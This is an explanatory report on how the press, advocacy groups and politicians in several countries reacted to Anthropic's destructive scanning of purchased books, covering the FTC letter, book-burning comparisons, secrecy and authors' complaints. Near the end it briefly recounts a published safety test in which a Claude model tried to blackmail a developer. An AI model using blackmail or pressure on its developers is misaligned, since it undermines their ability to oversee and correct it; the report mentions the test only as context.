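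Huxiu argues that museums and libraries should have bought any books they considered treasures, and can't expect an AI company to look after them for society. It proposes a register of rare books, a preference for non-destructive scanning, and a right for public institutions to buy such books first. That right would work only if libraries knew which books were about to be cut up, and they have had no chance to make an offer because the orders were anonymous and the lists secret.

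## Reactions in different countries

People reacted to Anthropic's book scanning in three waves: after the fair use ruling of June 2025, after the court opened the exhibits in January 2026, and in July and August 2026. The third wave was by far the largest, although nearly all the facts about Anthropic behind it had been public for months. It led more than a dozen groups to ask for a federal investigation, and a US senator accused AI companies of destroying books to hide evidence. As far as the public record shows, the third wave has not led to a new law or to any change in how Anthropic buys and scans books.

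### The first two waves

In summer 2025, reporters mostly treated the scanning as a surprising detail in a copyright case. The technology site Ars Technica wrote about it after the ruling, and within two weeks the story had reached India. Coverage then moved to the pirated files, because Anthropic might have to pay for those.

The Washington Post's report of 27 January 2026 started the second wave of reactions. Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, shared it with librarians the same day through the library news site infoDOCKET. In February, Literary Hub joked that AI companies were no longer just "metaphorically ripping off books". Landymore focused on the secrecy, the most important detail the exhibits had added to the ruling. Much of this follow-up appeared on sites whose readers were already interested in books or technology.

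### What set off the third wave

On 21 July 2026, the day after the settlement won final approval, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported on ISBNdb's offer to find books for AI developers. According to its headline, old books appeal to these companies because they are free of "AI slop", meaning poor machine-written text. The article showed readers what looked like a market open to any developer, beyond what one company had done in 2024 with Project Panama.

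Snopes traces the summer's rumours to that article. Four days later, Futurism ran a headline saying that AI companies were buying antique books and destroying them "at Incredible Scale". Posts on Instagram, Facebook and Reddit combined the July news with the sentence about secrecy from Anthropic's 2024 memo, and dozens of readers asked Snopes whether the story was true.

The only good measure of reach comes from X. On 29 July, a user named Shruti lamented "the sum of human thought, digitized and shredded" in a post that had 18 million views by late September, according to Bruggeman. Views count how often X showed the post, so one person can account for several, and a view doesn't imply agreement. Shruti also wrote that every scanned book disappears permanently from the physical world. This is true of the copy that is cut up, but most titles have other copies.

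Nobody has published a comparable figure for the first two waves. The third wave's wide spread is better evidence that it was larger. Euronews, for example, ran its 5 August article in at least seven languages besides English, including Turkish and Hungarian.

Two things probably kept the story going. Booksellers in many countries were receiving strange bulk orders, so reporters could interview someone local. Then, in August, Maiberg followed a hidden tracker to an Amazon warehouse, which gave the press a second company to write about. Anthropic still got most of the blame, partly because it was the only company whose internal plans a lawsuit had made public.

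### The United States

The most organised response was a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer law. More than a dozen groups, led by the Demand Progress Education Fund, signed it and sent it on 21 August. They argue that a large developer "starves the market" when it buys scarce books and destroys them, because start-ups then have to pay more for the same text or do without it. The groups do not want the FTC to restrict AI training, Axios reported.

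The letter relies on two parts of the FTC Act, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Section 5 bans unfair methods of competition. Section 6(b) lets the agency order a company to answer questions about its business, even if nobody has accused it of breaking the law. Section 6(b) may matter more here because the FTC could use it to ask Anthropic which titles it has cut up, information the company has never made public.

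The competition argument is plausible only for titles with very few copies left. A start-up that wants a common book can buy another copy, and it might license a scarcer one from the publisher or borrow it from a library and scan it, as Google did. Anthropic planned to scan at most two million books in six months, about 1.5 per cent of the 130 million it believed existed. But if several large developers bought the same obscure titles, there could be no copies left for a latecomer to buy, which is what the groups say they fear.

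Jack Nicastro responded to the letter in the libertarian magazine Reason. According to a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF, *AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026), his main points were that destructive scanning turns paper into digital text efficiently and helps companies comply with copyright law. Judge Alsup's ruling supports the second point, but that point doesn't rebut the letter, because a purchase can comply with copyright law and still harm competition.

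Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, criticized AI companies in a video that named Anthropic. He said they were often buying the only copy of a book and destroying it "so no one can see the evidence" of how they trained their models, according to WSHU's *Murphy says AI companies are destroying rare books* (2026). He added that they wanted people to forget what purely human work looks like.

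The evidence doesn't support either motive. Anthropic's papers and the court's findings suggest its reasons were cost, speed and copyright. Shredding the books also hides very little, since the company kept the page images and its own catalogue, and a court could order it to produce both. Nobody has confirmed that an AI company destroyed the only copy of a book, let alone that this happens often. WSHU mentions no bill from Murphy. It also gets the order of events wrong, since Anthropic pirated books first and bought them later.

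Writers also campaigned, though often on issues other than the destruction of books. WritersWeekly's *SEND THIS LETTER to Your Representative(s) and Senators* gave readers a letter asking Congress to stop AI companies from destroying old books. The Authors Guild, which had taken a delegation of authors to Congress before the summer, mainly wanted developers to get consent before training on copyrighted books, disclose what they had already used and put permanent labels on AI-generated text. According to TechRadar, the Guild also published AI licensing guidelines, which warn that continued harvesting of books could destroy the "ecosystem" that produces them.

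The campaigns to save old books and to secure authors' consent and payment would need different remedies. Scanning every book without cutting it and returning it to a shelf would satisfy the people who want to save old books, but authors would still have given no consent and received no licence fee. Licensing digital files from publishers would meet both demands for the books Anthropic licensed. The Copyright Alliance has tried to join the two causes. Cottrill Research's *This Is Troubling* quotes the Alliance as calling the matter a "free speech, social justice, and cultural heritage issue" as well as a copyright one.

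On 7 August 2025 the Library Copyright Alliance, which represents American library associations on copyright, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to appeal against the class certification in the lawsuit (*Bartz v. Anthropic Amicus Brief*, 2025). Authors Alliance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the advocacy group Public Knowledge joined the brief. The appeal was about whether so many copyright owners could sue together, so the brief isn't evidence that librarians approved of cutting up books. The library associations do not seem to have taken a prominent position on the destruction of books.

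### Britain

The project had critics on both the left and the right of the British press. On 29 July Midlane reported it for the left-wing outlet Novara Media, which said that AI companies were buying antiquarian books "en masse". No published evidence supports that description of Anthropic's purchases. He also quoted a bookseller who had "mixed feelings", because the orders cleared unsold stock but the books ended up in a pulping plant. The quotation came from 404 Media, so the bookseller may not have been British.

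An essayist in the conservative weekly The Spectator, writing from the Bodleian Library in Oxford, objected mainly to the symbolism of destroying so many books. He or she also regretted that the books couldn't go to local libraries, second-hand shops or charities. Anthropic couldn't have donated the books it had cut up, and giving away intact ones would have weakened its fair use defence.

The essay also wrongly presents the buying as Anthropic's next step after the piracy lawsuit. Anthropic was already looking for printed books in spring 2024, months before the suit. Neither writer asked for a change in the law.

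### The Netherlands and the rest of Europe

Pieter de Vries, the bookseller in Haarlem who had ignored an email asking for 3,001 titles, learned weeks later from a Dutch journalist that the request was connected with AI. "I was shocked!" he told Sataua. The request had little effect on his business, since he sells expensive old books and rarely gets email orders for more than one. He thought the effect might have been different for dealers who sell second-hand books in bulk. Nothing connects the request to Anthropic, so the Dutch reaction was to the wider trade in books for AI.

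In Germany, the international broadcaster DW released a four-minute video in English on 6 August. *Why is Anthropic destroying millions of books?* (Beierlein and Nguyen, 2026) asked whether the contents of the books were lost forever. If a book survives only as Anthropic's scan, its text still exists but the public can't read it.

The broadcaster 3Cat covered Catalan booksellers' worries. It reported that antiquarian dealers around the world were on alert because of sudden sales that looked automated, according to Ground News' *Buying Old Books to Train an AI and Destroy Them*.

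In France and Italy, the clearest sign of interest in the scanning is Euronews' translated coverage. Eight Italian publishers had objected to the settlement because they wanted to be included in it, and their objection did not concern the destruction of books. There is little sign of an organised response to the scanning in any of these countries or in Japan, and no sign of a statement from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency.

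### Panama, Morocco and India

Panama's press covered the story on 9 June 2026, between the second and third waves. The daily La Prensa ran it in its lifestyle section, and less than two hours later Newsroom Panama published what looks like an English translation under the same headline. The country's name in the headline probably explains the interest. The English article quotes no Panamanian official or writer objecting to the project.

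In Morocco, Le360 published an article on 6 August that explains the law but quotes nobody in the country. It sets out why Alsup allowed the scanning but not the pirated library, and it correctly says that the settlement did not change his ruling on the scanning.

Indian media covered the story early. On 5 July 2025, NDTV's *Anthropic Destroyed Millions Of Books To Train Its AI Models* (2025) retold the Ars Technica report and added Claude's answer to a question about the destruction: "It's like being built from a library's ashes." This answer isn't a company statement. A language model can produce a regretful or cheerful answer depending on the wording of the question.

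### China

Chinese commentators wrote more about what the project meant than the press in most other countries. The technology outlet 新智元 wrote that Silicon Valley's developers see the world's bookshelves as a mine of human knowledge that nobody has fully exploited. It described the $1.5 billion settlement as the price of a pass, equal to about 0.16 per cent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at the time. That reading overstates what the settlement did, because Alsup had allowed the scanning of bought books before Anthropic agreed to pay.

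新智元 then asked who would preserve the books, and compared AI companies with the Internet Archive. The Archive has about 70 scanning operators, one of whom scanned about 18,000 books in ten years. The Archive took 20 years to reach its two millionth book. Anthropic's plan allowed six months for the same number, a rate 40 times as fast.

Others in China were less alarmed, including the Huxiu essayist who called the talk of book burning a misunderstanding.

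### Is it like burning books?

The most common complaint of the summer was that the project resembled book burning. The American art magazine Hyperallergic's newsletter *AI Is the New Book Burning* (2026) introduced an opinion piece by the writer Ed Simon and placed Anthropic in a "long, tyrannical tradition". The Spectator referred to Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* and to the chutes in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that carry inconvenient documents to a furnace. Gonzales titled his essay "Burning the Past to Build the Future".

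People who burn books usually want to stop others from reading them, whereas Anthropic bought books for their text and did not try to remove every copy. Goldin, a librarian who strongly opposes the project, also says it looks nothing like the burnings most people picture. She considers it a new kind of destruction, in which a company keeps the text and throws away the object.

The book trade's ordinary practices further weaken the comparison with book burning. A bookseller cited in Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books* admitted that cutting up books reminds people of burning them, but said that books are recycled every day. He had received anonymous orders for obscure titles, though none for anything of antique value. According to 新智元, Edinburgh bookseller Derek Walker gave the example of an academic book printed in 100 copies, 75 of them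 in libraries, which is scarce on the market even though destroying one copy does little harm.

The comparison is strongest for a book with no other copy. If Anthropic destroyed that copy and kept its scan private, readers would lose the text as completely as if the company had meant to suppress it.

### Secrecy

Many people took the secrecy requested in the memo as a sign of shame, though the motive may have been at least partly commercial. Anthropic also did not hide the work from its staff. Snopes found that all employees could read the memo, which included an instruction not to discuss the project in public areas or with outsiders.

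Commercial secrecy is a good reason to hide a purchase before making it, but a weaker reason to keep the titles secret two years later, after a court has described the whole method. A full list might still help competitors work out what Anthropic trains on, but Anthropic could avoid that by letting a library check the list confidentially.

### Unpaid authors

The first sale rule fully answers the complaint that authors earned nothing from Anthropic's second-hand purchases. The Guild's demand for consent is different because it concerns what the company did with the text afterwards.

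Even authors who received settlement money were divided. One of the three who brought the lawsuit had mixed feelings about the outcome, according to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*. NPR suggested that the case might be a bigger win for AI companies than for publishing, because the court allowed training as long as the developer pays for the books. The comparison is fair, but Alsup's ruling on training did not depend on payment.

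### Private control of shared culture

Kate Oh of the Demand Progress Education Fund complained that the scanned text ends up in a private database "subject to corporate censorship and manipulation". A developer can change its model's answers about a book, even though the printed copies stay the same.

Alsup's ruling gives Anthropic a reason to keep the database private, though not for books that are out of copyright.

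Bruggeman argues that some books may do more good as training data than sitting unread. His example is a copy of *Slow Wine 2012*, a guide to Italian vineyards, in a bookseller's basement in Idaho. He is probably right about that copy, as long as readers can find another. Oh's complaint applies mainly to titles that few or no libraries own.

### Anthropic's reputation for responsibility

Anthropic presents itself as an unusually careful AI company, so some people judged it more harshly than they would have judged a rival. NDTV ended its report by describing a safety test in which a Claude model had tried to blackmail a developer in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic had published that embarrassing result itself, which makes it awkward that the company told staff to keep quiet about Project Panama.

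Anthropic's piracy is a better reason to doubt its reputation for responsibility than its decision to cut up books it owned. The company bought books only after it had downloaded millions of pirated ones, and it kept the pirated files after it stopped training on them. A defender could fairly answer that Anthropic's claim to responsibility is mainly about the dangers of AI, and that buying books was more responsible than pirating them.

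### What Anthropic said in public

Anthropic declined to comment when the two sides announced their settlement on 26 August 2025, the Associated Press (2025) reported. In July 2026 its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told NPR that "training AI on books is fair use under copyright law". Her statement did not mention the cutting of the books.

Later that month, when reporters asked about the books themselves, a spokesperson gave Sataua a fuller answer, saying that Claude learns from public web data, datasets Anthropic acquires commercially and data it generates itself. The spokesperson also gave the same denial about rare books that Anthropic gave several other news organisations.

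In October 2026, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that the courts had not settled how copyright law applies to training. That was more cautious than Sridhar's statement to NPR three months earlier. In none of these responses did Anthropic explain why it had wanted secrecy, say how many books it had destroyed, or offer to save or donate any.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic has not announced any changes to its practices, such as non-destructive scanning, checks for last copies or a donation scheme. In July 2026 it still described its book purchases in the present tense. The FTC has not announced an investigation into the destruction of books, and Murphy's video and the letters to Congress do not seem to have led to a bill restricting the practice.

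Other companies and booksellers made small changes. ISBNdb took down its offer to AI developers after 404 Media reported on it. Some dealers began to cancel bulk orders or hold back copies they considered special. In January, the wholesaler Ingram had already offered publishers the option of stopping such sales of their titles.

Elon Musk made the most specific promise when he said that SpaceX's AI team would spare rare books. He did not say how the team would identify them, and SpaceX has not published any rules for doing so.
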